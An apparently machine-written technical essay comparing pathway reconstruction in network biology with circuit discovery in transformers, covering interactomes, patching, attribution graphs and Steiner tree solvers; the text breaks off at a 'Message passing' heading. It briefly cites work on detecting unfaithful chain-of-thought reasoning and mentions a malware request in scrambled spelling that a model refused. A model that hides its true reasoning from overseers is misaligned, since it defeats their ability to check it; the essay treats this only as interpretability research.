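# Using pathway-inference methods from network biology to extract connected mechanisms from transformers

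## Signalling pathways and transformer circuits

Pathway reconstruction methods in computational biology take a large network of known protein interactions and a list of molecules singled out by an experiment, and return a small connected part of the network that could plausibly link those molecules. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, has a similar problem. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, contains thousands or millions of internal connections, and researchers want to find the few that produce a particular behaviour. Both fields therefore search a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, for the part that matters. Biologists have worked on their problem for decades and have documented many of their methods' failures, so interpretability researchers might borrow from their work, though how much they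 can borrow depends on what the nodes and edges represent in each graph.

### How a signal travels from receptor to gene

Cells respond to their surroundings through signalling pathways. *A Framework for Benchmarking Pathway Reconstruction Algorithms* (Talluri, Figueroa-Reid and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pathway as a series of molecular interactions that begins with a stimulus, often a molecule binding to a receptor, and ends in a change to gene expression, protein activity or cell behaviour.

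A much-studied example is the RAS–ERK pathway, which helps to control cell growth. A growth factor binds to a receptor on the cell surface, such as EGFR, the epidermal growth factor receptor. The inner end of the receptor then becomes active and attaches phosphate groups to the receptor itself. An adaptor protein called GRB2 docks there with a partner, SOS, which switches on RAS, a small protein at the membrane. Three enzymes follow in series, with RAF adding phosphates to MEK and MEK adding phosphates to ERK. The last step raises ERK's activity 50,000-fold, according to *Navigating the ERK1/2 MAPK Cascade* (Martin-Vega and Cobb, 2023). Active ERK moves into the nucleus and regulates transcription factors, the proteins that turn genes up or down.

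The linear textbook pathway is a selection that biologists have made from a dense web of interactions in the cell. Martin-Vega and Cobb count more than fifty proteins other than RAF that RAS can act on, list several enzymes other than RAF that can activate MEK, and report that ERK has hundreds of targets. One of those targets is MEK1, a form of MEK. ERK attaches a phosphate to MEK1 that helps other enzymes switch it off, which creates a feedback loop.

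### What an experiment measures and what it misses

In *Linking Proteomic and Transcriptional Data through the Interactome and Epigenome*, Huang, Clarke and colleagues (2013) compared two lines of human brain-tumour cells. One line carried about two million copies per cell of a mutant EGFR that is permanently active. The other carried a version of the mutant with its enzyme activity disabled. An earlier mass spectrometry survey had found phosphates at 100 sites on 88 proteins in these cells, and the team found 1,623 genes whose activity differed between the two lines. These data identified altered proteins and altered genes, but not the steps between them.

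To fill the gap, the team first identified 297 transcription factors that could have caused the gene changes. They then searched a database of known protein interactions for reliable links between the 88 proteins and these candidates, using a variant of the Steiner tree method, which connects marked nodes with the lowest total edge weight. The resulting network had 172 proteins and 199 interactions. Of these proteins, 65 came from the phosphate survey and 63 from the candidate transcription factors. The remaining forty or so had no direct evidence and were included only because they connected the others.

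Huang and colleagues then treated the cells with drugs against highly connected proteins in the network that the measurements alone had not revealed. A large fraction of the drugs changed cell survival, so the search had found proteins that matter to these cells. The experiment doesn't show whether the signal runs along the edges they drew, because a drug that disables a protein can disturb many of its interactions at once.

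The database in this example is an *interactome*, the network of known interactions among a cell's proteins, with a confidence score for each interaction. *Pathway reconstruction* means selecting the part of an interactome that plausibly links the molecules an experiment singled out. Magnano and Gitter (2021), in *Automating parameter selection to avoid implausible biological pathway models*, distinguish it from module detection, which divides a network into clusters, and from network propagation, which finds relevant regions but typically does not choose particular edges within them. With pathway reconstruction, researchers do not have to test every interaction in the laboratory. Talluri and colleagues use the human physical network from the STRING database, which has 738,805 edges, of which 210,667 remain after they discard the low-confidence ones.

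Those edges are a poor map of any particular cell. In yeast, one of the best-studied organisms, public databases list about 200,000 interacting pairs, but the true number of direct contacts is estimated at 20,000 to 40,000. In *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping* (2026), Lambourne, Yadav and colleagues tested samples of these data in the laboratory. Only about 5% of the listed pairs belonged to datasets that the tests supported as direct contacts, and those pairs covered between a quarter and a half of the estimated network. The human map is less complete, with coverage below 20% according to the review *Precision Medicine Through Network Language* (2026). The maps also overlap little. In *State of the interactomes* (2024), Wright, Colton and colleagues compared 45 human networks of various kinds and found that 73.5% of the 23.6 million reported interactions appeared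 in only one of them.

STRING's standard network also does not record which protein regulates which. *The STRING database in 2025* (Szklarczyk, Nastou and colleagues, 2024) describes its first directed network, built partly by having a language model extract regulatory statements from the literature. The extraction had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 73.5%. Another gap is that databases pool findings from many cell types. *A tissue-specific atlas of protein–protein associations enables prioritization of candidate disease genes* (Laman Trip, van Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) estimates from protein levels in 7,811 tissue samples that over a quarter of protein associations are specific to a tissue. The evidence for each association is indirect, namely that the amounts of the two proteins rose and fell together.

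Biologists have no definitive answer against which to check pathways inferred from inputs like these. Magnano and Gitter ran four reconstruction methods on 15 pathways from a curated database and recorded the best overlap that any parameter setting achieved. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the best overlap exceeded 0.3 in only 4 of the 60 combinations of method and pathway. The low scores may be partly due to the curated pathways, which are incomplete.

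### The computation graph of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

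These components communicate through the *residual stream*, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. A component takes the current sum as its input and adds its own output to it. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this out as

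$$x_i = e + \sum_{j<i} y_j, \qquad y_i = f_i(x_i)$$

up to a change of symbols. Here $e$ is the embedding, $x_i$ is the input of component $i$, $f_i$ is the computation that the component performs and $y_i$ is its output. (For attention heads, which work side by side within a layer, the sum covers only components further upstream.) Because each earlier output is a separate term in the sum, every component has a direct connection to every later one, however many layers lie between them.

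A *computation graph* represents a transformer as nodes, which may be attention heads, MLP layers or learned features, and directed edges that carry one node's output to a later node. *MechRL* (2026), a paper on automated circuit search, counts roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often use for circuit research. Bhaskar and colleagues report 3.88 million for CodeLlama-13B. GPT-2 small has far more routes from input to output than edges, about 10¹⁷. Each of its 12 layers has 12 heads and an MLP, and a route can pass through one head or none, then through the MLP or around it, which gives 26 options per layer.

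*Patching*, the basic way to find out which of these connections matter, means replacing an internal value with the value from another input and measuring the change in the output. In one standard task, the prompt says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The researcher runs the model on this clean prompt and stores the internal values, then does the same with a corrupted prompt that uses other names and has a different answer. In a third run, the researcher repeats one of these runs but replaces a single value with the stored value from the other, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions of patching. Putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, and restoring a clean value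 in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

Each patch needs its own run of the model, so patching every edge of GPT-2 small takes some 32,000 runs per prompt. Researchers usually estimate the effects instead. An *attribution score* is such an estimate, usually from gradients, of how much an edge or node contributes to an output. For the edge from $j$ to $i$ the simplest version is

$$a_{j\to i} = (y_j - \tilde{y}_j)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}$$

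Here $\tilde{y}_j$ is the output of $j$ on the corrupted prompt, $x_i$ is the input of $i$, and $M$ measures the behaviour, for instance as the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The first factor is the change that a patch would make, and the second is how sensitive $M$ is to changes in $x_i$. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for this work, reports that scoring all edges together takes one forward and backward pass.

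The formula assumes that the output changes linearly, which it generally does not. A popular refinement, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Its scores are still noisy. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) computed them on ten samples of the same task and saw 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 switch between helping and hurting. The choice of method matters even more. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected components for the same task with EAP-IG and with another method. The two selections had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, which is less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's selections for two *different* tasks.

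A *circuit* is a part of the computation graph proposed as the mechanism of a given behaviour. To test one, researchers keep its edges and fill all the others with values from the corrupted prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues prefer this to deleting the edges because the sums then stay within the range that the model normally handles. *Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is replaced. They state the search as a minimisation:

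$$\min_{C}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(p_G(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y\mid x,\tilde{x})\big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ge c$$

The objective is to find the circuit $C$ that leaves out at least a fraction $c$ of the edges and whose predictions differ least from those of the full model $G$, averaged over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. In CodeLlama-13B, this method found circuits for a logic task that matched the model's performance with 0.04% of its edges. These circuits still have about 1,500 edges, too many to follow by eye.

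### Where the two problems differ

| | Interactome | Transformer's component graph |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A protein | An attention head or MLP layer |
| Edge | A reported interaction between two proteins | One component's output entering a later component's input |
| Source of noise | Missing and false interactions, unmeasured proteins | Attribution scores |
| Direction known? | Often not | Always |
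| Loops? | Yes, as when ERK acts back on MEK1 | None within one pass through the model |
| Cost of an intervention | A laboratory experiment, usually on a whole gene | One run of the model, on a node or a single edge |

Biologists can intervene on a large scale. *How to Understand the Cell by Breaking It* (Markowetz, 2010) describes collections of yeast mutants that each lack a gene, and the use of RNA interference to silence genes across whole genomes. But these techniques remove or reduce a protein, so they don't show which of its interactions mattered. In a transformer, patching can target one edge without changing the component's other connections.

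Edge scores also mean different things in the two networks. A STRING score estimates how likely an association is to be real, given all the evidence, and a high score does not imply that the interaction is strong or active in the cells under study. In a transformer, every edge is known to exist, and its attribution score estimates its effect on one behaviour. An algorithm that favours high scores therefore avoids doubtful edges in a STRING network but selects edges with large effects in a transformer.

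Even with complete knowledge of the wiring, researchers must still choose what to count as a node. When Li and Subramani used attention heads and MLP layers, disabling one task's circuit hurt performance on that task barely more than disabling another task's circuit did. When they used individual neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of the prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit.

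All this weakens the usual reason for wanting a connected answer. Biologists want connected pathways because their instruments miss some proteins, and a route linking the detected proteins suggests which ones were missed. A researcher with full access to a model can record every internal value, so no component is hidden. Connection is also easy to achieve in a transformer, because any component takes the embedding directly as input and adds directly to the final output, so two edges are enough to link it to both.

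Requiring a circuit to be connected is harmless when it only means removing stranded components, because this leaves faithfulness unchanged. A component with no kept incoming edge receives only corrupted inputs, so it produces exactly its corrupted output and its outgoing edges have no effect. A component with no route to the output has no effect either. It is harder to decide whether to add weakly scored edges to connect a strongly scored component. These edges may be real steps that the scoring missed, but if their low scores are correct, adding them only makes the circuit diagram look complete.

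There is little direct evidence on whether requiring a connected answer helps researchers to find causes or only gives them tidier diagrams, and the question remains open. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the usual step-by-step selection of edges with an exact optimiser that maximises the total score under connection rules. The totals rose significantly, but faithfulness improved only modestly, and they attribute this modest improvement to the quality of the scores. Both procedures returned connected circuits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of connection. No published study appears to have run a Steiner-tree solver on a transformer's graph. The nearest work uses integer programming, maximum flow or a search for the strongest paths.

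## Building the weighted graph and choosing its end points

Before most algorithms can select a pathway, a researcher has to use the evidence to assign a cost to each edge and a prize to each relevant node, and choose the sources and targets, the nodes where the signal starts and ends. These decisions determine much of the result. Biologists have conventions for making them, but only some make sense for a transformer.

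### Costs and prizes from protein data

In *Network Modeling Identifies Patient-specific Pathways in Glioblastoma*, Tuncbag, Milani and colleagues (2016) used phosphate measurements from eight human brain tumours grown in mice. They took protein interactions from a public database, each with a confidence score $s$, discarded those below 0.5 and gave each of the rest a weight of $1-s$. An algorithm that minimises total weight therefore tends to select well-supported interactions.

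The other common conversion is $-\log s$. If $s$ is the probability that an interaction is real, and errors in different interactions are independent, the probability that a whole route is real is the product of its scores. Logarithms turn that product into a sum:

$$\sum_{e}-\log s_e = -\log\prod_{e} s_e$$

The shortest path is then the one whose edges are most likely to all be real. Tuncbag and colleagues interpret $1-s$ in the same way because their score is already based on log-likelihoods. For an ordinary probability, $1-s$ is a good approximation to $-\log s$ only when $s$ is near 1. At $s=0.9$ the two values are 0.1 and 0.105, but at $s=0.1$ they are 0.9 and 2.3, so the logarithm penalises a single weak link much more heavily.

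Prizes come from the experiment rather than the database. For each tumour, the team set a protein's prize to the absolute log fold change in its phosphorylation. This is the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio of its phosphorylation level in that tumour to the average across all eight, so a doubling and a halving give the same prize. If a protein had several measured sites, the team used the largest change. *Reconstruction of the temporal signaling network in Salmonella-infected human cells* (Budak, Eren Ozsoy and colleagues, 2015) used the same rule, after removing changes that were not statistically significant or that varied too much between replicates.

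Proteins with prizes are the *terminals*, the nodes that the answer should include because the data mark them as relevant. A protein without a prize may still be active. For example, the tumour survey detected phosphates only on tyrosine, one of several amino acids that can carry them, so it missed the phosphate that MEK1 carries on a serine. The algorithm still included MEK1 in all eight networks as a *Steiner node*, a node that joins terminals but has no evidence of its own. The team then tested MEK1 directly and found that its phosphorylation was raised in seven of the eight tumours.

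Tuncbag and colleagues used prior knowledge to choose sources. They required every branch of the network to start at a cell-surface receptor, but let the algorithm decide which ones by adding an artificial root node with an edge to every receptor and a small penalty for each such edge used. In the tumour they describe in detail, the final network contained about 3% of some 500 receptors. Budak and colleagues used timing instead. They had measurements from 2, 5, 10 and 20 minutes after infection, and when they assigned directions to the edges, they treated the proteins active at the first time point as sources and those active at the last as targets. In their brain-tumour study, Huang and colleagues used the transcription factors inferred from changes in gene activity as targets.

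### An example graph

A graph with six nodes shows how these choices interact. S is the input and T is the output, which the answer must include. Nodes A and B have prizes of 0.5 each, while H and C have none.

| Edge | Score | Cost (1 − score) |
|---|---|---|
| S→A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A→B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B→T | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| S→H | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| H→T | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| S→C | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C→T | 0.4 | 0.6 |

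In a cell, S might be a receptor, T a transcription factor, and A and B two proteins whose phosphorylation changed. In a transformer, S would be the embedding of the prompt, T would be the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens, and the other nodes would be components or learned features.

Suppose a researcher keeps only the three highest-scoring edges. S→A and B→T come first, and S→H and H→T tie for third. Whichever of the tied edges the researcher keeps, no complete path connects S to T, because the edge from A to B is missing and H lacks either an incoming or an outgoing edge. If the researcher ran this "circuit" with corrupted values on every other edge, nothing from the clean prompt would reach T, and the output would match that of the corrupted prompt.

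This happens in real models too. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that selecting the top-scoring edges can often leave no path from input to output.

The graph has three complete routes, and their ranking depends on the conversion:

| Route | Sum of 1 − s | Product of s | Sum of −log s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→H→T | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.02 |
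| S→A→B→T | 1.1 | 0.081 | 2.51 |
| S→C→T | 1.2 | 0.16 | 1.83 |

The route through H has the lowest total weight under both $1-s$ and the logarithm. The route through A and B ranks second under $1-s$ but last under the logarithm, because one of its edges has a low score. That score may reflect measurement error, which has different causes in cells and transformers.

### Choosing nodes and scoring edges in a transformer

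Attention heads and MLP layers make the smallest graphs, but a single head or layer can do many unrelated jobs. Individual neurons, the units inside an MLP, are finer-grained. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb to agree with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have", counting the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, so these circuits were about as small as those built from learned features. Circuits built from the values just before the MLP's final matrix multiplication were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's output.

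Gradient-based scores can put a false weak link in the middle of a real chain, like the one between A and B. The score is close to zero wherever the gradient is, even if replacing the value would change the answer. This happens when a unit is saturated, so that small changes in its input no longer affect its output. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing the knowledge in language models, warns that saturation often yields "broken" circuits that lack important intermediate nodes. Attention heads also have this problem when they place almost all their attention on one position. Gradients then tend to underestimate the effect of removing an earlier node, according to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

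Integrated gradients, the refinement behind EAP-IG, reduce the problem. With $e$ and $\tilde{e}$ for the clean and corrupted embeddings, and the other symbols as before, the score becomes

$$a_{j\to i} = (y_j-\tilde{y}_j)\cdot\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde{e}+\frac{z}{Z}(e-\tilde{e})}$$

Mueller and colleagues use $Z=5$ steps, which require a handful of passes through the model. A variant that interpolates inside each layer multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers.

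Direct patching avoids the approximation, but it does not always give better circuits. Mueller and colleagues compared it with integrated gradients by measuring how far circuits of many sizes depart from the full model, where 0 is best. On the task of naming the person who receives an object, directly patching every edge scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small and integrated gradients scored 0.03. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, direct patching scored 0.49, integrated gradients scored 0.02, and randomly chosen edges scored 0.72. Direct patching is so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples, which could explain some of the gap. It also measures each edge separately, and the sum of those effects may not predict what happens when a circuit drops thousands of edges together.

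Arora and colleagues used a faster alternative called RelP, which treats attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each activation function as constants when it computes gradients. It needs one backward pass and did better than integrated gradients with ten passes in almost all their comparisons. The resulting graphs were still large. The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons can have up to 500,000 edges between them, and the method needed about 100,000 of these to exceed 80% faithfulness.

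Researchers also have to decide how to treat edges with negative scores, which push the model away from the right answer. Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed score to find the parts that help the model, and by absolute score to find everything that affects the behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a study of adversarially trained models, also uses absolute scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a compromise by Nikankin and colleagues, who take a fixed share of edges from the top positive scores and the rest by absolute value. They chose that share separately for each model and task, and in other runs resampled the data to find edges whose scores stay positive.

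An edge with a score of −0.6 has a cost of 0.4 if the researcher drops the sign and 1.6 if not. Dropping the sign therefore treats an edge that suppresses the answer as a good step toward it. The protein studies discard the same information by using absolute fold changes, so a biologist has to go back to the original data to find out whether a signal activates or inhibits its target.

### Prompts, sources and targets

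In a transformer, the usual target is the difference between two logits, the raw scores that the model gives to candidate next tokens. The corrupted prompt matters as much as the target. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random name.

The corrupted prompt also determines the sources. If a token is the same in both prompts, its embedding does not change, so the factor $y_j-\tilde{y}_j$ is zero and every edge from it scores zero. A model may rely heavily on the word "gave" to work out who received the mango, but if both prompts contain "gave", its embedding can't appear as a source. Biologists who compare treated with untreated cells face a similar limit, because a protein that the response needs receives no prize if it does not change.

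Suitable pairs of prompts are hard to construct for ordinary text. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied errors on standard benchmarks without a second prompt. They located the first wrong token in the model's answer and attributed the difference between its logit and that of a better alternative. Substituting the alternative for the error had to put the model back on a correct course. With this and other checks, they found usable pairs of tokens for 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Arora and colleagues also tried scoring without pairs, comparing each neuron's value with zero, and still found compact circuits of neurons.

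When an answer is long, researchers must also choose which token to explain. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, found that tracing every token of a model's written reasoning takes too much computation. They select a few informative tokens in each sentence and trace back from the last of them.

A graph from a single prompt describes one answer. Averaging scores over a data set gives a graph for a task, but the average can mislead when the model uses different routes for different prompts. If S→A is strong in half the prompts and B→T in the other half, both edges can score highly in the average graph even though no prompt uses them together. An algorithm that joins A to B would produce a route from S to T that the model never follows. A simple check is to draw graphs for several individual prompts before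 averaging.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

The most detailed graphs use learned features as nodes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gets these features from a *transcoder*, a separate network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. The transcoder has a very large number of features, but only a few are active at once, and many correspond to concepts people can recognise. In the paper's cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

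A transcoder is an imperfect copy. In an 18-layer research model, the largest one matched the original model's top prediction on about half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the team therefore adds back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version of it. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. The result, a *local replacement model*, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It also has a convenient property: the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The weight of an edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is

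$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ measures how active the earlier feature is on this prompt, and $w_{s\to t}$ measures how strongly it connects to the later one. The weighted edges and the nodes they connect form an *attribution graph*, which the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* can compute for models with trained transcoders. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. Pruning typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

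The corrections for the transcoder's mistakes appear in the graph as *error nodes*, one for each layer and token position. They have edges to later nodes but none coming in, and Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere". A researcher tracing a signal back towards its source can't go past an error node, just as they can't go past a missing interaction in an interactome. One prompt in the study asked for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

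Error nodes are in one way easier to deal with than missing interactions, because their position and size are known. In one example graph, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. With single-layer transcoders, the figures were 78% and 37%. Those graphs have longer chains, and one missing feature is enough to break a chain. Biologists have no comparable figure for a particular pathway and can only estimate the coverage of the whole interactome.

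Error nodes also cannot fill gaps the way a Steiner node such as MEK1 can. The interactome lists MEK1's interactions on both sides, but an error node has no incoming edges, so no algorithm can route a path through it. Deleting error nodes is not safe either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing those in the residual stream severely disrupts the model.

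Frozen attention leaves another gap, which no node marks. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but does not show why the model attended to that word. A graph can therefore have few error nodes and still omit the interesting step.

### From attribution scores to costs

The weights in an attribution graph need rescaling before they can serve as edge lengths in a shortest-path search, because each is in the units of its own target. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values, or set negative weights to zero, and divide so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Each weight is then a share $s$ of the target's input, and the strength of a path is the product of its shares. The natural edge length is $-\log s$, because it makes the shortest path the strongest one. The simpler $1-s$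 works badly because a feature with hundreds of inputs has mostly tiny shares, so nearly every edge would have a length close to 1 and the algorithm would do little more than minimize the number of edges.

Edge attribution scores need different treatment because they estimate an edge's effect on the final output, which already includes everything downstream. Multiplying them along a route would count the later steps repeatedly, so the logarithm has no clear meaning for them. A researcher can divide each score by the largest to get $s$ and use $1-s$, as in the example graph, but this is a rule of thumb. One exceptionally large score would push $1-s$ towards 1 for every other edge.

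Prizes are harder to justify than in biology. In the tumour study, the prizes and costs came from separate sources, an experiment and a database. In a transformer it is tempting to derive both from the same scores. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a common way to score a node, which is to add up the absolute scores of its edges. A prize calculated like this would reward the algorithm twice for the same evidence, and nodes with many edges would gain most. Ameisen and colleagues instead add up the strengths of all paths from a node to the output, using

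$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A$ is the matrix of shares and $I$ the identity matrix. Between pairs of features, this influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier one, so it contains real information, but it still comes from the edge weights. Patching each node directly would give more independent evidence. Prizes for features whose labels match the topic would too, although they would import any bias in the labels.

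Error nodes also complicate the choice of sources. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which traces how models prepare for words they have yet to write, lists error nodes as sources alongside the token embeddings. This describes the graph accurately, but a search for a connected mechanism could then start at an error node close to the output and skip the computation the researcher wanted to find. It seems better to accept only token embeddings as sources and to report the influence of the error nodes separately, as the part of the behaviour that the graph can't explain.

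## Selecting a mechanism with Steiner trees

Once the edges have costs and the relevant nodes have prizes, an algorithm can search for a connected part of the graph that has a low total edge cost and contains most of the evidence. Biologists often treat this as a Steiner tree problem, which computer scientists have studied for decades and can now solve quickly on networks of several thousand proteins.

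### Trees, prizes and forests

The classical Steiner tree problem is to connect a given set of terminals with the smallest total edge weight. The solution may include non-terminal nodes, called Steiner nodes, where they reduce that total. It is always a tree, a connected graph without loops, because removing an edge from a loop would reduce the total weight and leave everything connected.

This version requires every terminal, which is risky with experimental data because a protein flagged by mistake may lie far from the others in the interactome. The algorithm would then have to include a chain of doubtful interactions to reach it. In the *prize-collecting Steiner tree* problem, the algorithm can leave out a terminal by forfeiting its prize. The *prize-collecting Steiner forest* also allows several separate trees, which makes sense if several pathways respond at once.

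Tuncbag, Gosline and colleagues (2016), in *Network-Based Interpretation of Diverse High-Throughput Datasets through the Omics Integrator Software Package*, describe a widely applicable tool for the forest problem. Omics Integrator looks for the forest $F$ that minimises

$$f(F)=\beta\sum_{v\notin F}p(v)+\sum_{e\in F}c(e)+\omega\kappa$$

The first term adds up the prizes $p(v)$ of all the nodes left out and multiplies the sum by $\beta$. The second adds up the costs $c(e)$ of the edges in the forest, where each cost is one minus the edge's confidence score. In the third term, $\kappa$ is the number of trees and $\omega$ is the charge for each one. (An optional parameter, $\mu$, lowers the prizes of highly connected proteins.)

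Raising $\beta$ increases the penalty for omissions, which gives larger networks. At $\beta=0$, the best network is empty. Raising $\omega$ gives fewer trees, because joining two trees removes a penalty of $\omega$, which is worthwhile whenever the total edge cost of the connecting path is less than $\omega$.

Most solvers handle only a single tree, so the software turns the forest into one. It adds an artificial node, the *dummy root*, and links it to every node where a tree may start, with an edge of cost $\omega$. It then finds the best tree that contains the dummy root and deletes the root and its edges. Each remaining piece is one tree of the forest. Each piece was connected to the root by a single edge, so the deleted edges have a total cost of $\omega\kappa$.

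By default, a tree can start at any terminal. Tuncbag and colleagues allowed only receptors as starting points in their study of eight brain tumours, and set $\omega$ to 0.001. In a transformer, a researcher can link the dummy root only to the token embeddings. If the search respects edge directions, the resulting tree then excludes error nodes, because no edges lead into them.

Omics Integrator also limits the number of edges between the dummy root and any terminal, and its developers suggest a limit between 5 and 10. This range may be too low for a transformer. Routes in GPT-2 small can pass through as many as 24 components, so a limit of 10 would rule out the longer ones.

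### The example graph with and without directions

In the example graph from the previous section, the answer must contain S and T, which a researcher can ensure by giving them very large prizes. A and B have prizes of 0.5 each. With $\beta=1$ and a single tree, the main candidates are:

| Tree | Edge costs | Forfeited prizes | Total | Possible with directions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S–H–T | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | Yes |
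| S–H–T, with A attached to S | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | Yes |
| S–H–T, with A attached to S and B to T | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | No |
| S–A–B–T | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | Yes |

If the solver ignores edge directions, the best tree is S–H–T with A and B attached as leaves, for a total of 1.0. It collects both prizes and avoids the high-cost edge between A and B.

A biologist might be content with this answer. The database often doesn't record which protein acts on which, so T could be regulating B. Either way, the tree gives a short list of proteins to test.

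In a transformer, however, the edge runs from B to T, so B has no input in this tree and A's output reaches no other component. The circuit therefore behaves like S→H→T, and the solver has counted the prizes of two components that contribute nothing.

When edges have directions, the solver must find an *arborescence*, a tree in which a directed path leads from the root to every other node. The only edge into B is A→B, so the solver must use it to include B. The best answer is now the chain S→A→B→T, with a total of 1.1. A solver that ignores directions would miss the whole chain, although its total is only 0.1 lower.

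Biologists who need edge directions sometimes add them after an undirected search. Budak and colleagues first ran the forest algorithm on an undirected interactome to find proteins that their measurements of infected cells had missed. They then used a second optimisation to choose directed edges that fitted the order in which proteins became active. The final network had 658 proteins and 869 interactions, of which 322 were not in the original interactome. When they skipped the forest step, they got scattered fragments of three or four proteins. Adding directions afterwards would not help in the example graph, because the undirected search has already discarded A→B.

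Even a directed tree can contain dead ends, because an arborescence has a path from the source to every node but not necessarily from every node to the target. With $\beta=0.3$, the best answer in the example is S→H→T with A attached to S as a dead end. Its objective value is 1.05, compared with 1.1 for both the chain and S→H→T alone. A researcher who wants every edge to lie on a route from input to output must remove dead ends or forbid them with extra constraints.

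### Why the problem is hard

The hard part is choosing the Steiner nodes. Each node without a prize can be in or out, so 30 of them give about a billion combinations, and an interactome has thousands of such nodes. Once the nodes are fixed, fast algorithms can find the minimum spanning tree, which is the tree that connects them with the lowest total edge weight.

The Steiner tree problem is *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph. Some special cases are easy. With only two terminals, for example, the problem reduces to finding a shortest path. There are three main approaches to the general problem, and they differ in what they guarantee.

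#### Primal-dual approximation

The best-known approximation is the algorithm of Goemans and Williamson. *Prize-Collecting Steiner Tree* (Ahmadi, Gholami and colleagues, 2024) explains it as colour spreading along edges, each drawn as a line as long as its cost. Colour spreads from every node at the same speed until the node has used up its prize. When an edge is fully coloured, the algorithm adds it to the tree, and the nodes at its two ends form a group that shares the remaining prizes. This continues until everything is connected to the root, whose supply of colour never runs out. The algorithm then removes groups that ran out of colour, unless other nodes need them to stay connected.

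In the example graph, colour enters S–A and B–T from both ends and fills them after 0.05 units of time. H has no prize, so S–H and H–T fill from one end only, which takes 0.4 units. Edge A–B would fill at 0.45 units, but by then A and B are already connected through H. C joins later, and the final step removes it. The algorithm therefore returns the tree with A and B as leaves, the best undirected answer.

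On any undirected graph, the total for this algorithm's answer is at most twice the optimum. Ahmadi and colleagues improved the factor to 1.7994 by running the algorithm repeatedly with reduced prizes and combining it with a solver for the classical problem. Such improvements have a limit, because finding a Steiner tree within a factor of 96/95 of the best is NP-hard. Computer scientists use "prize-collecting Steiner forest" for a different problem, in which the aim is to connect specified pairs of nodes. Adding a dummy root turns the biologists' forest problem into a tree problem, so the guarantees for trees apply to it.

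The guarantees don't extend to directed graphs, even those without cycles. The directed problem includes, as a special case, set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest groups that together contain every item on a list. No fast algorithm for set cover can guarantee a solution within a constant factor of the optimum, unless NP-hard problems like this one have fast exact solutions.

#### Message passing

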